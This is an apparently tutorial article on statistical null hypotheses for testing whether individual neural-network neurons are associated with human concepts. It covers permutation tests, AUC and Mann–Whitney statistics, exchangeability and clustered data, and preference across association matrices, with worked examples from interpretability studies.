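# Null hypotheses for neuron–concept association in neural networks

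## Neurons, concepts and what a null hypothesis does

A null hypothesis for neuron–concept association states exactly what measurements from a neural network would look like if its neurons had no special tie to human concepts such as "contains a dog". Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, test such hypotheses to decide whether an apparent match between a neuron and a concept is more than chance. They test different null hypotheses, so depending on the paper, a "significant" result can mean that a neuron has some statistical relation to the concept, or that it matches the concept better than the neurons around it, randomly chosen directions, or an untrained copy of the network.

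Neuroscientists have long argued over "grandmother cells", hypothetical nerve cells that respond to only one thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for an artificial counterpart in TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

### Activations, labels and scores

A network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation for the input. With M inputs and N neurons, the activations fill a table of M rows and N columns. A concept is a label on each input, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so C concepts fill a second table of M rows and C columns.

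*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "neuron" only for the intermediate dimensions of a language model's feed-forward blocks, and "concept" for any human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) more broadly studies any "unit" that gives one number per input, including directions that combine many neurons. An input can be a whole image, a single pixel or a single token (a word or piece of a word). The labels may come from an annotated dataset, paid raters or another model. In every case, the data consist of a column of activations paired with a column of labels.

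Take eight photographs, with made-up activations for two neurons and labels for two concepts:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "dog" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

An association score condenses one activation column and one label column into a single number. Three such scores recur in the literature.

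Mutual information measures how much the label reduces uncertainty about the activation:

I = Σ p(a, b) · ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ], summed over every activation value a and label b.

Mutual information is zero exactly when activation and label are independent. It ignores the direction of the association, so a neuron whose activation falls for dogs can score as high as one whose activation rises for them. Activations are real numbers, so the analyst must either bin them or use an estimator for continuous values.

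AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without it:

AUC = (pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₁ × n₀),

where n₁ inputs have the concept and n₀ do not. A value of 0.5 means no tendency either way. Oikarinen and colleagues call this quantity "inverse AUC", because they reserve the plain name for the opposite arrangement, in which the label predicts whether the neuron is active.

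Intersection over union (IoU) needs a threshold. The analyst counts the neuron as active on some top fraction of the inputs and then computes

IoU = (inputs where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (inputs where at least one of the two holds).

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate IoU with six animal pictures and a neuron that is active on the two dogs and the cat. The label "pet" scores 1, the narrower "dog" scores 0.67, and "animal", which fits all six pictures, scores 0.5. IoU therefore falls when a label is too narrow or too broad.

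These are the scores for the eight photographs, with each neuron counted as active on its top four. Mutual information uses the same active/inactive split and natural logarithms.

| Pair | AUC | IoU | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, "dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Neuron 1, "outdoors" | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Neuron 2, "dog" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Neuron 2, "outdoors" | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

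The AUC values form an association matrix with one row per neuron and one column per concept: (1.00, 0.69) for neuron 1 and (0.50, 0.94) for neuron 2. In a real study, the matrix has hundreds or thousands of rows. AUC and mutual information give different results for neuron 1 and outdoor scenes. The AUC shows a positive association because the outdoor photograph has the higher activation in 11 of the 16 possible pairs. The mutual information is zero because splitting the activations into active and inactive discards that ordering.

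### Why clean matches are rare

Neuron 1 has a perfect score for dogs but also some association with outdoor scenes. Such mixtures are to be expected. A layer with N neurons has only N mutually perpendicular directions, so, as Knauer and Rodner point out, a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction. It can still represent them with directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose two neurons must represent three concepts that seldom occur together. The network can give "beach" the activations (1, 0), "dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and "car" (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. The two activations together identify the concept, but neuron 2 alone goes up for dogs and down for cars, and "dog" changes the activation of both neurons. Representing more concepts than neurons in this way is called superposition, and a neuron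 that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every neuron of the older language model GPT-2 XL and then predict each neuron's activations from its description. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached a correlation of 0.8 or more between predicted and actual activations. This result is consistent with polysemanticity but does not measure it, because some of the low correlations may be due to poor descriptions or poor predictions by GPT-4. Polysemanticity matters for a test of association because a neuron can have a real association with dogs without being specific to them, and a layer can carry information about dogs even if no single neuron in it scores well.

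### A permutation test by hand

Whether an AUC of 0.94 on eight photographs is remarkable depends on what scores unrelated labels would produce. A significance test compares the observed score with those scores. The null hypothesis is the claim that the effect is absent, stated precisely enough to calculate probabilities. The test statistic is the number computed from the data, here an association score. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value does not measure the strength of an association, because with enough inputs even a trivial association gives a tiny p-value.

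The statistician Ronald Fisher illustrated these ideas with a tea-tasting experiment. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a text that goes back to his 1935 book, a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them into the two groups. The null hypothesis is that the order of pouring has no influence on her judgments. Fisher argued that her own claim could not serve as the null because "she can sometimes tell" is too vague to give a distribution. He added that an experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never establish it. A high p-value for a neuron therefore does not show that the neuron and the concept are unrelated.

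The calculation for the photographs is the same as for the cups. Neuron 1's four highest activations all fall on the four dog photographs, so its AUC is 1. If labels and activations are unrelated, the four "dog" labels are equally likely to fall on any four of the eight photographs. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to choose four photographs in order, and each set of four appears in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible placements. Only one puts all four labels on the four highest activations, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. An analyst who would have been equally impressed by a neuron whose four lowest activations fell on the dog photographs should count that placement too and report 2/70, or about 0.029.

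This is a permutation test, which rearranges the labels, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how many rearrangements do at least as well as the real one. The choice of statistic can change the p-value even when the data and the null stay the same. For neuron 2 and "outdoors", only 2 of the 70 placements give an AUC of 0.94 or more, so p is 0.029. For IoU, three of the neuron's four active photographs are outdoors. Sixteen placements do exactly that well and one does better, so p is 17/70, about 0.24. The results differ because IoU ignores how close the one missed outdoor photograph was to the cutoff for counting as active.

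Small samples also limit how low the p-value can be. Three labels can be placed on six photographs in 20 ways, so the p-value cannot be below 1/20, even for a neuron that perfectly separates labelled from unlabelled photographs.

### Random shuffles

Seventy placements are easy to list. For 100 inputs with 50 labels the number is about 10²⁹, and the analyst draws B random shuffles instead. If b of these null draws give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the Monte Carlo p-value is

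p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The smallest p-value a permutation test can give with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. A p-value of one in a million takes at least 999,999 shuffles, which matters in practice when a study corrects for many tests.

The added 1 stands for the real, unshuffled data, which is one of the possible arrangements. Leaving it out is a common mistake. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the effect of this mistake in genetics, where researchers often reported b/B. If the null is true, b is equally likely to take any value from 0 to B, so b/B equals zero with probability 1/(B + 1). If 30,000 genes with no effect are each tested with 1,000 shuffles, about 30 will have a p-value of zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. The same can happen in a search over 30,000 neuron–concept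 pairs.

Any error in the formula with the added 1 is on the cautious side. In an example from Phipson and Smyth with two groups of five, 100 random shuffles and no draw as extreme as the data, it gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. Extra shuffles can't make up for having too few inputs. With 999 shuffles of the eight photographs, the perfect placement would turn up again about 14 times by chance, giving a result of about 0.015, close to the exact 1/70.

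### What makes shuffling legitimate

Treating the 70 placements as equally likely assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. This is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed. For example, if four "dog" labels are dealt at random onto eight photographs, the labels are not independent, because once photograph 1 has one, the probability that photograph 2 has one drops from 1/2 to 3/7. They are still exchangeable, because the dealing does not distinguish between photographs.

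Fisher described how the assumption of exchangeability can fail. If someone had put sugar into all the milk-first cups and none of the others, a taster who couldn't tell whether the milk went in first would still separate the two groups by sweetness. The chance of a perfect score would then be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70. Video frames can produce the same error. Suppose the eight pictures are frames from two clips with different lighting, and only one clip has a dog in it. A neuron that responds to the lighting ranks all the frames of one clip above all the frames of the other, so it has an even chance of looking like a perfect dog neuron. Fisher's remedy was to assign the treatments at random. Interpretability researchers can seldom do that, because they usually work with existing photographs and can't choose which ones contain dogs. They have to argue for exchangeability from how the data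 was collected.

The choice of permitted shuffles also affects whether the test is valid. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that random shuffles give a valid test when they are drawn from a set that forms a group. A group includes the shuffle that changes nothing, the reverse of every shuffle in the set, and the result of doing any two of its shuffles in a row. They consider Phipson and Smyth's argument incomplete because it left out this condition. Some studies have used only "balanced" shuffles, which fill each new group half from one old group and half from the other. With eight photographs, this would keep the 36 placements that put two "dog" labels on real dogs and two elsewhere. Balanced shuffles do not form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that they lead to too many false rejections, even though the restriction looks like a clean way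 to remove the signal.

### What to shuffle

The tests so far shuffle the labels and keep everything else fixed. Geneticists recognized early that there are other options. Their data also form a table, with genes in place of neurons and patients in place of inputs, and they ask whether a set of genes is associated with a disease. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, separated methods that test a gene set on its own from methods that test it against the remaining genes. The review *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* gives the usual names for the two null hypotheses. Under a self-contained null, the genes in the set do not differ between patient groups, and under a competitive null, they do not differ more than the other genes do. Both can be worth testing, and they can give different results. If half the neurons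 in a layer respond to dogs, a given neuron may easily pass a test against shuffled labels and fail one against its neighbours. Phipson and Smyth recommend shuffling samples rather than genes where there is a choice, since genes are rarely independent of one another. Neurons in the same layer process the same inputs, so they may not be independent either.

Researchers who study neurons in neural networks have more ways to construct a null than geneticists do, because they can rotate a network's axes, randomise its weights or delete parts of it. The meaning of any reported p-value therefore depends on what the analyst shuffled or replaced to produce the null.

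| Null hypothesis | What the analyst shuffles or replaces | What holds if the null is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-independence null | the labels | the given neuron's activation is statistically independent of the given concept label |
| No-preference null | the neurons and the concepts in the association matrix | no neuron has a preferential tie to any concept, and no concept to any neuron |
| Arbitrary-concept null | the concept | the neuron follows the concept no better than it follows arbitrary labels of the same size and structure |
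| Random-direction null | the axes of the layer | neurons match concepts no better than randomly rotated axes do |
| Randomised-network null | the weights | the trained network scores no better than the same architecture with randomised weights |
| Matched-ablation null | the neuron removed | removing the neuron harms behaviour that depends on the concept no more than removing a comparable neuron does |

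A p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that the analyst simulated. Neuron 1's p-value of 1/70 came from reassigning labels among the photographs, so it is evidence against the pair-independence null. It doesn't show whether a random direction in the same layer would separate the dogs just as well, or whether the network would be worse at recognising dogs without neuron 1.

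## The null that one neuron and one concept are independent

The pair-independence null concerns one column of activations and one column of labels, and nothing else in the network. Let A be the neuron's activation on a randomly drawn input and B the input's label. Under the null, for every value a,

P(A ≤ a and B = 1) = P(A ≤ a) · P(B = 1).

Under this null, the neuron's activations have the same distribution on inputs with the concept as on inputs without it. If F₁(a) is the probability that the neuron's activation is at most a on an input with the concept, and F₀(a) is the same probability for an input without it, then the null is F₁(a) = F₀(a) for every a.

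### The Mann–Whitney test

Shuffling the labels tests this null with any association score. For AUC there is a shortcut, the Mann–Whitney U test (or Wilcoxon rank-sum test). The analyst ranks all activations from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the n₁ inputs with the concept to get R₁, and computes

U = R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 and AUC = U / (n₁n₀).

*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits the link between U and AUC to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil. In the eight-photograph example, the outdoor photographs have ranks 4, 6, 7 and 8 on neuron 2, so R₁ is 25. U is then 25 − 10 = 15, and the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94, as before.

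If the null is true and there are no ties, the AUC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)].

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to plan how many judgements a study needs for a given AUC to be significant. For the eight photographs, the standard error is 0.217, so an AUC of 0.94 is 2.02 standard errors above 0.5. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022, compared with the exact value of 0.029. The approximation is rough with eight inputs but good with hundreds. Many neurons output exactly zero on a large share of inputs, which creates ties, and statistical software reduces the standard error to account for them.

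An AUC of 0.5 is a weaker condition than independence. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, shows this with two bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. A value from one curve is equally likely to be above or below a value from the other, so the AUC is 0.5 even though the distributions differ. In 10,000 simulated datasets with 1,000 values from each curve, the AUC averaged 0.50001, with a standard deviation of 0.0155. A neuron would behave like this if its activation were strongly positive for some dogs, strongly negative for others, and near zero for everything else.

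Grendár concludes that textbooks misstate the null, which is actually AUC = 0.5. This correction matters little for rejecting independence, because independence implies an AUC of 0.5, so evidence against 0.5 is also evidence against independence. It matters more when a result is not significant. The usual standard error for two groups of 1,000 is 0.0129, so a test at the 5% level would reject in only about 10% of Grendár's simulated datasets, despite the thirtyfold difference in spread. A high Mann–Whitney p-value is therefore compatible with many kinds of dependence, including some that mutual information would detect.

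### INVERT

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, combined this test with a search for labels. They worried that earlier methods, which chose labels by IoU, often reported small positive scores that could be due to chance. Their method, INVERT, scores every candidate concept by AUC for a given neuron and returns the best one. The candidates include logical combinations such as "dog OR llama". The search builds these one concept at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step. The analyst can set a minimum share of images that a label must cover, because the highest AUCs usually go to very narrow labels.

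Most of the experiments used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle". Their published formula for AUC counts only pairs in which the concept image has the strictly higher activation. A neuron that outputs zero on every image therefore scores 0, the same as a neuron with lower activation on every concept image than on any other image. It would score 0.5 if tied pairs counted half, as they do in the definition of AUC that Oikarinen and colleagues use.

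Bykov and colleagues checked the score on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In three classifiers, INVERT identified the right ImageNet class for 73% to 87% of these neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection, an IoU-based method. They illustrated the significance test on neuron 592 of a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier. A poor label, included for contrast, had a two-sided p-value of 0.35, while all the labels that INVERT chose had p-values below 0.005. The test can thus screen out a bad label, but it is less informative about the good ones, because INVERT picked them as the best of many candidates and the p-values are not corrected for that search.

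A statistically significant label can also describe a neuron poorly. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, INVERT gave neuron 154 of another classifier, ResNet18, the label "African chameleon", and the association was significant at the 0.05 level. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Rejecting independence may well have been correct in the first case, but "African chameleon" would have misled anyone who took it as a description of the neuron.

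### Concept Induction

A research group at Kansas State University tests its labels on images it did not use to find them, so the search for a label does not distort the p-value. The group's first study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), used ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes. The current result comes from *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026), which repeated the procedure on another scene collection, SUN2012.

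Sen Sarma and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of scene and recorded the activations of the 64 neurons in one of its last layers. For each neuron, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. In a step called Concept Induction, a logic program then searched a hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for a description that fits the first set and not the second. They used the resulting label as a search term to download up to 100 images from Google. They checked the label on 80% of these images and counted it as confirmed if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. They then used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the neuron's activations on the remaining 20% with its activations on images downloaded for other labels.

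They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the test at the 0.05 level. The three that failed were "cars" (neuron 28), "plant" (neuron 40) and "field" (neuron 50). *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) had tested 20 neurons on ADE20K and rejected the null for 19. The exception was a "building" neuron with a p-value of 0.0995.

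These are four of the 32 neurons from the 2026 study, with the figures from the test images:

| Neuron and label | Target images that activate it | Other images that activate it | Median activation, target | Median activation, other | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, "crosswalk" | 95% | 23% | 3.20 | 0.00 | < 0.00001 |
| 0, "snowy mountain" | 95% | 53% | 5.99 | 0.23 | < 0.00001 |
| 23, "fence" | 100% | 79% | 3.07 | 1.61 | 0.00063 |
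| 28, "cars" | 95% | 73% | 1.58 | 1.03 | 0.27 |

Neuron 0 is a clear case for rejecting independence. In the larger set of images used to check its label, it was active on 95.00% of the snowy mountains, but also on 52.57% of the images downloaded for other labels. If 50 of every 1,000 images showed a snowy mountain, the neuron would be active on about 48 of those 50 and about 499 of the other 950. Only about 9% of the images that activate it would show a snowy mountain.

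"Active" here seems to mean any activation above zero. The early ADE20K tables label their percentages as activations above 80% of the neuron's maximum, but *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists identical figures for activations above zero. The 2026 data are consistent with this, since the median activation for non-target images is exactly zero whenever fewer than half of them activate the neuron.

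A stricter cutoff reduces false positives. In the error-margin study, the ADE20K neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two directions of a highway) was active on 85% of non-target images, but it exceeded 40% of its maximum on only 20% of them and 60% of its maximum on only 3%. A stricter cutoff can also miss some images that show the concept. Neuron 0's much higher median for snowy mountains suggests that it would detect them better with a cutoff well above zero, but the Mann–Whitney p-value does not give that cutoff or measure how well it would work.

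### Labels with more than two values

Researchers can test the same null on counts. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, searched the language model Llama 3 for neurons tied to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They gave the model unfinished sentences and counted a neuron as active if its estimated contribution to the predicted next word was in the top 5% of its layer. For each part of speech, they kept the 100 most frequently active neurons per layer, then applied a chi-squared test to each neuron's four counts.

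Saki Norouzi and colleagues considered two versions of the test. A test of independence compares active and inactive counts across the four parts of speech. A goodness-of-fit test uses only the active counts and compares them with the proportions in the dataset. They chose goodness of fit because it kept fewer neurons without making a later classifier less accurate. It keeps fewer because, if a neuron is active on a share s of the sentences, its independence statistic equals its goodness-of-fit statistic divided by (1 − s). With s = 0.4, a goodness-of-fit value of 6 corresponds to an independence value of 10. The cutoff for p = 0.05 is 7.81 in both versions, so this neuron is significant only under the test of independence.

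Even under the stricter version, 5,228 of the 6,623 preselected neurons passed. That pass rate is hard to interpret because the preselection used the same sentences as the test and favoured neurons that were often active for a particular part of speech.

### Why large samples reject almost any pair

In a trained network, exact independence is rarely plausible. A neuron that responds to green textures will have slightly different activations for dogs than for other subjects if dogs are more often photographed on grass. Whether a test detects such a difference depends largely on the number of inputs. With the 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the formula for the standard error gives these thresholds:

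| Images with the concept | Standard error of AUC under the null | Smallest AUC above 0.5 with two-sided p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.580 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.525 |
| 10,000 | 0.0032 | 0.506 |

A single ImageNet class has 50 positives, and a broad category can have thousands. Two bell curves of equal width give an AUC of 0.506 when their centres are about 2% of a standard deviation apart. A neuron with this AUC would be useless as a detector, but its association with the concept would be statistically significant.

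Small samples cause the opposite problem. Sen Sarma and colleagues had about 20 target images per label in their test set. With 600 other images, a neuron would need an AUC of about 0.63 to reach significance. Their "cars" neuron had a z-score (the distance from the null value in standard errors) of 1.10 in the expected direction. With four times as many images of each kind and the same AUC, the z-score would double to 2.20 and the p-value would fall from 0.27 to about 0.03. The label would then count as statistically validated, even though the neuron would be no better at picking out cars.

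### Minimum effects and confidence intervals

One answer is to test a minimum-effect null, which allows for a weak association. For example, the null could be that the AUC is at most 0.7. Grendár shows how to test any chosen AUC value. The usual standard error does not apply here because it assumes that the two distributions are the same.

The replacement is easy to compute. For each input with the concept, the analyst finds the share of the other inputs that have a lower activation. The mean of these shares is the AUC. Let s₁ be their standard deviation, and let s₀ be the standard deviation of the corresponding shares for the inputs without the concept. In large samples,

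standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀).

Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.80 for an ImageNet class with 50 images, and s₁ is 0.20. The second term is negligible with 49,950 other images, so the standard error is 0.20/√50, or 0.028. The observed AUC is 0.10 above the minimum of 0.70, or about 3.5 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002. The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or roughly 0.74 to 0.86.

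A second neuron might have an AUC of 0.53 for a category with 10,000 images. Its p-value against independence would be about 10⁻²⁰, compared with about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the first neuron, so ranking the two by p-value would put the much weaker association first. The second neuron's confidence interval would run from 0.524 to 0.536, well below 0.7, so the minimum-effect null would not be rejected.

Another advantage of confidence intervals is that more data makes the estimate of an association more precise, whereas in a test of independence it mostly makes rejection more likely. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between a neuron's estimated and true score, for AUC and several other measures. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so four times as many inputs halve it.

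The bootstrap also gives an interval, by repeatedly drawing inputs from the dataset with replacement and recomputing the AUC. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a neuron-level study of hallucination in medical language models, reports bootstrap intervals. One for Llama-3.1 runs from 0.837 to 0.848, which excludes 0.7 as well as 0.5.

The analyst has to choose the minimum AUC by judgement, and should do so before looking at the scores. A neuron that passes may still respond to many images without the concept. If neuron 0 was tested on 20 images of snowy mountains and about 600 other images, its z-score of 6.18 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.9. It would probably pass a minimum of 0.7 and still be active on half of the other images.

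### Inputs that belong together

All the formulas so far assume that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same text are not, and neither are repeated visits by the same patient. Suppose a hospital dataset has 20 patients with 50 visits each, and 10 patients have diagnosis Q. Suppose also that a neuron responds to a trait that stays the same across visits, such as blood group, and has an AUC of 0.60 for the diagnosis.

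With 500 visits on each side, the usual standard error is 0.018, so the AUC is 5.5 standard errors above 0.5 and the two-sided p-value is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But if each patient's 50 activations are identical, the data contain only 20 separate observations. The standard error for 10 patients against 10 is 0.132, and the p-value is about 0.45. Shuffling individual visits, like using the usual formula, wrongly treats them as independent, because it splits one patient's visits between the two diagnosis groups, which could never happen in the real data.

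The analyst can fix this by shuffling whole patients. The analyst reassigns the 10 diagnoses among the 20 patients, gives all of a patient's visits the same new label, and recomputes the AUC. There are 184,756 ways to assign the diagnoses. Shuffles of whole patients form a group, as Hemerik and Goeman require. Patients must still be exchangeable. For example, if patients with the diagnosis come in more often, the analyst should shuffle only among patients with similar numbers of visits.

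For language models, the right shuffle depends on the concept. A label such as "comes from a medical text" applies to a whole text, so the analyst shuffles labels between texts. A label such as "is part of a quotation" changes within a text and tends to come in runs. To keep these runs intact, the analyst can swap complete label sequences between texts of the same length. Shuffling the labels of single tokens would break up the runs and underestimate how much scores vary by chance.

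The same problem affects bootstrap intervals, which are too narrow if the analyst resamples visits instead of patients. Extra visits by the same 20 patients add little information about a trait that never changes, far less than extra patients would.

### The claim that a rejection supports

For neuron 0, rejecting the null supports the claim that its activation depends on whether an image came from a search for "snowy mountain". Images from one search can share more than their subject. Dalal and colleagues noticed this in 2024 with a "crosswalk" neuron. The crosswalk images that failed to activate it were mostly computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

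The strength of an association can also change from one dataset to another. The "central reservation" neuron was active on 85% of the non-target images from Google but on only 45% of those from ADE20K. Rejecting the null is therefore evidence of some dependence in the dataset tested, and a claim about other images needs a test on those images.

Rejecting independence does not show a preference either. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons in the 2026 study have the label "snowy mountain", and the test rejects independence for all six. None of these tests compares neuron 0's response to snowy mountains with the other five neurons' responses, or with its own response to any other single concept. A claim of preference needs such comparisons across the association matrix, so Knauer and Rodner start from a different null.

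## The null that neurons and concepts have no preference for each other

The no-preference null concerns the whole association matrix instead of a single pair. Under this null, Knauer and Rodner write, "no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept", and likewise no concept is preferentially associated with any neuron. They also describe the associations as exchangeable. Both terms are ambiguous. "Preferentially" can refer to a comparison between neurons or between concepts, and the meaning of "exchangeable" depends on which shuffles the analyst has in mind.

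### Preferred neurons and preferred concepts

A concept has a preferred neuron if one neuron stands out in the concept's column of the association matrix. A neuron has a preferred concept if one concept stands out in the neuron's row. These made-up AUC values show that one can hold without the other:

| | "dog" | "car" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
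| Neuron 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Neuron 1 is the preferred neuron for "dog", with 0.80 against 0.60 for the others. But "dog" is not neuron 1's preferred concept, because the neuron tracks "car" equally well and "outdoors" better. Neuron 2's preferred concept is "outdoors", but it is not the preferred neuron for "outdoors", because two other neurons track that concept equally well and neuron 1 tracks it better. Neuron 4 is the preferred neuron for "car", and "car" is its preferred concept.

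*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) estimates how much each neuron contributes to a classifier for a concept, alone and together with other neurons. Wang, Lee and Qi sorted the columns of the resulting matrix to find the neurons most responsible for a concept, and the rows to find neurons that contribute to several concepts. In the older image classifier VGG-19, neuron 445 of one layer contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore". Someone who looked only at the "mammal" column could easily have called it a mammal neuron. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because every mammal is also a vertebrate and an animal.

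A neuron can also depend on a concept when neither has a preference for the other. Suppose that every neuron in a layer responds to brightness, and that photographs with any of the listed concepts tend to be brighter than the rest. Every entry of the matrix might then be 0.70. With 500 labelled photographs among 50,000, each score would be about 15 standard errors above 0.5, so the analyst would reject independence for every pair. Yet no neuron stands out in any column, and no concept stands out in any row. The no-preference null can therefore be true whether every neuron in a layer follows every concept or no neuron follows any.

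### Neuron effects, concept effects and pair effects

Neuron 1's score for "outdoors" also stands out in both its row and its column, but for a less interesting reason than neuron 4's score for "car". Neuron 1 is generally responsive, and all the neurons follow "outdoors" well. Neuron 1 scores 0.20 more than neuron 2 on all three concepts, and neuron 2 scores 0.15 more on "outdoors" than on "dog". Adding both differences to neuron 2's score of 0.60 for "dog" gives 0.95, exactly neuron 1's score for "outdoors".

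To separate the two cases, write the score of neuron i for concept j as

sᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + gᵢⱼ.

Here m is the overall level, aᵢ the neuron effect, bⱼ the concept effect and gᵢⱼ the pair effect. The overall level is the mean of the whole matrix, which is 0.73 in the example. The neuron effect is the row mean minus the overall level, and the concept effect is the column mean minus the overall level. The pair effect is whatever remains:

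| | "dog" | "car" | "outdoors" | Neuron effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Neuron 2 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Neuron 3 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Neuron 4 | −0.09 | +0.18 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Concept effect | −0.08 | +0.01 | +0.07 | |

Neuron 4 and "car" have a pair effect of +0.18, while neuron 1 and "outdoors" have only +0.03. Even that 0.03 comes from neuron 4's unusually high score for "car". Pair effects add up to zero in every row and column, so one exceptional score produces smaller, compensating effects in all the other cells. If neuron 4 scored 0.60 for "car" instead, all twelve pair effects would be zero.

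Pair effects also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose two neurons have mutual information of 0.1 and 0.2 with one concept, and 0.2 and 0.4 with another. The second neuron scores twice as high as the first on both concepts, so there are no pair effects after taking logarithms. On the original scale, the pair effects are ±0.025. AUC has a related problem near its maximum of 1, because a neuron that scores 0.95 cannot gain another 0.15. An analyst claiming a pair effect should choose the scale before looking at the scores and check whether the effect survives on another reasonable scale.

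### Three versions of the null

The decomposition gives three null hypotheses, which differ in the effects they allow:

| Null | What the analyst shuffles | What stays the same | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-entries null | all scores, across the whole matrix | only the overall collection of scores | some difference between neurons, concepts or pairs |
| Within-concept null | the scores in each column, separately from the other columns | each concept's collection of scores | neuron effects or pair effects |
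| Additive null | the estimated pair effects | the estimated neuron and concept effects | pair effects |

The all-entries null is the most literal version of "no preference", since it rules out a preferred neuron for any concept and a preferred concept for any neuron. It is also the easiest to reject for uninteresting reasons. Suppose 500 neurons have no relation to any label, and one concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs while another appears in 10,000. AUC varies much more by chance for the rare concept. If the neurons vary independently, the best score will typically be about 0.62 for the rare concept and 0.51 for the common one. Because scores from the two columns are not interchangeable, a test can reject the all-entries null even though every neuron is independent of every concept.

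The within-concept null avoids this problem by comparing each score only with other scores for the same concept. In the four-neuron matrix, the analyst might ask whether neuron 1's mean score of 0.85 is unusually high. When each column is shuffled separately, a neuron reaches that mean only if it receives the top scores for "dog" and "outdoors" and one of the two highest scores for "car". The two top scores land on the same neuron with probability 1/4, and that neuron then has a 1/2 chance of a high enough score for "car", so the p-value is 1/8.

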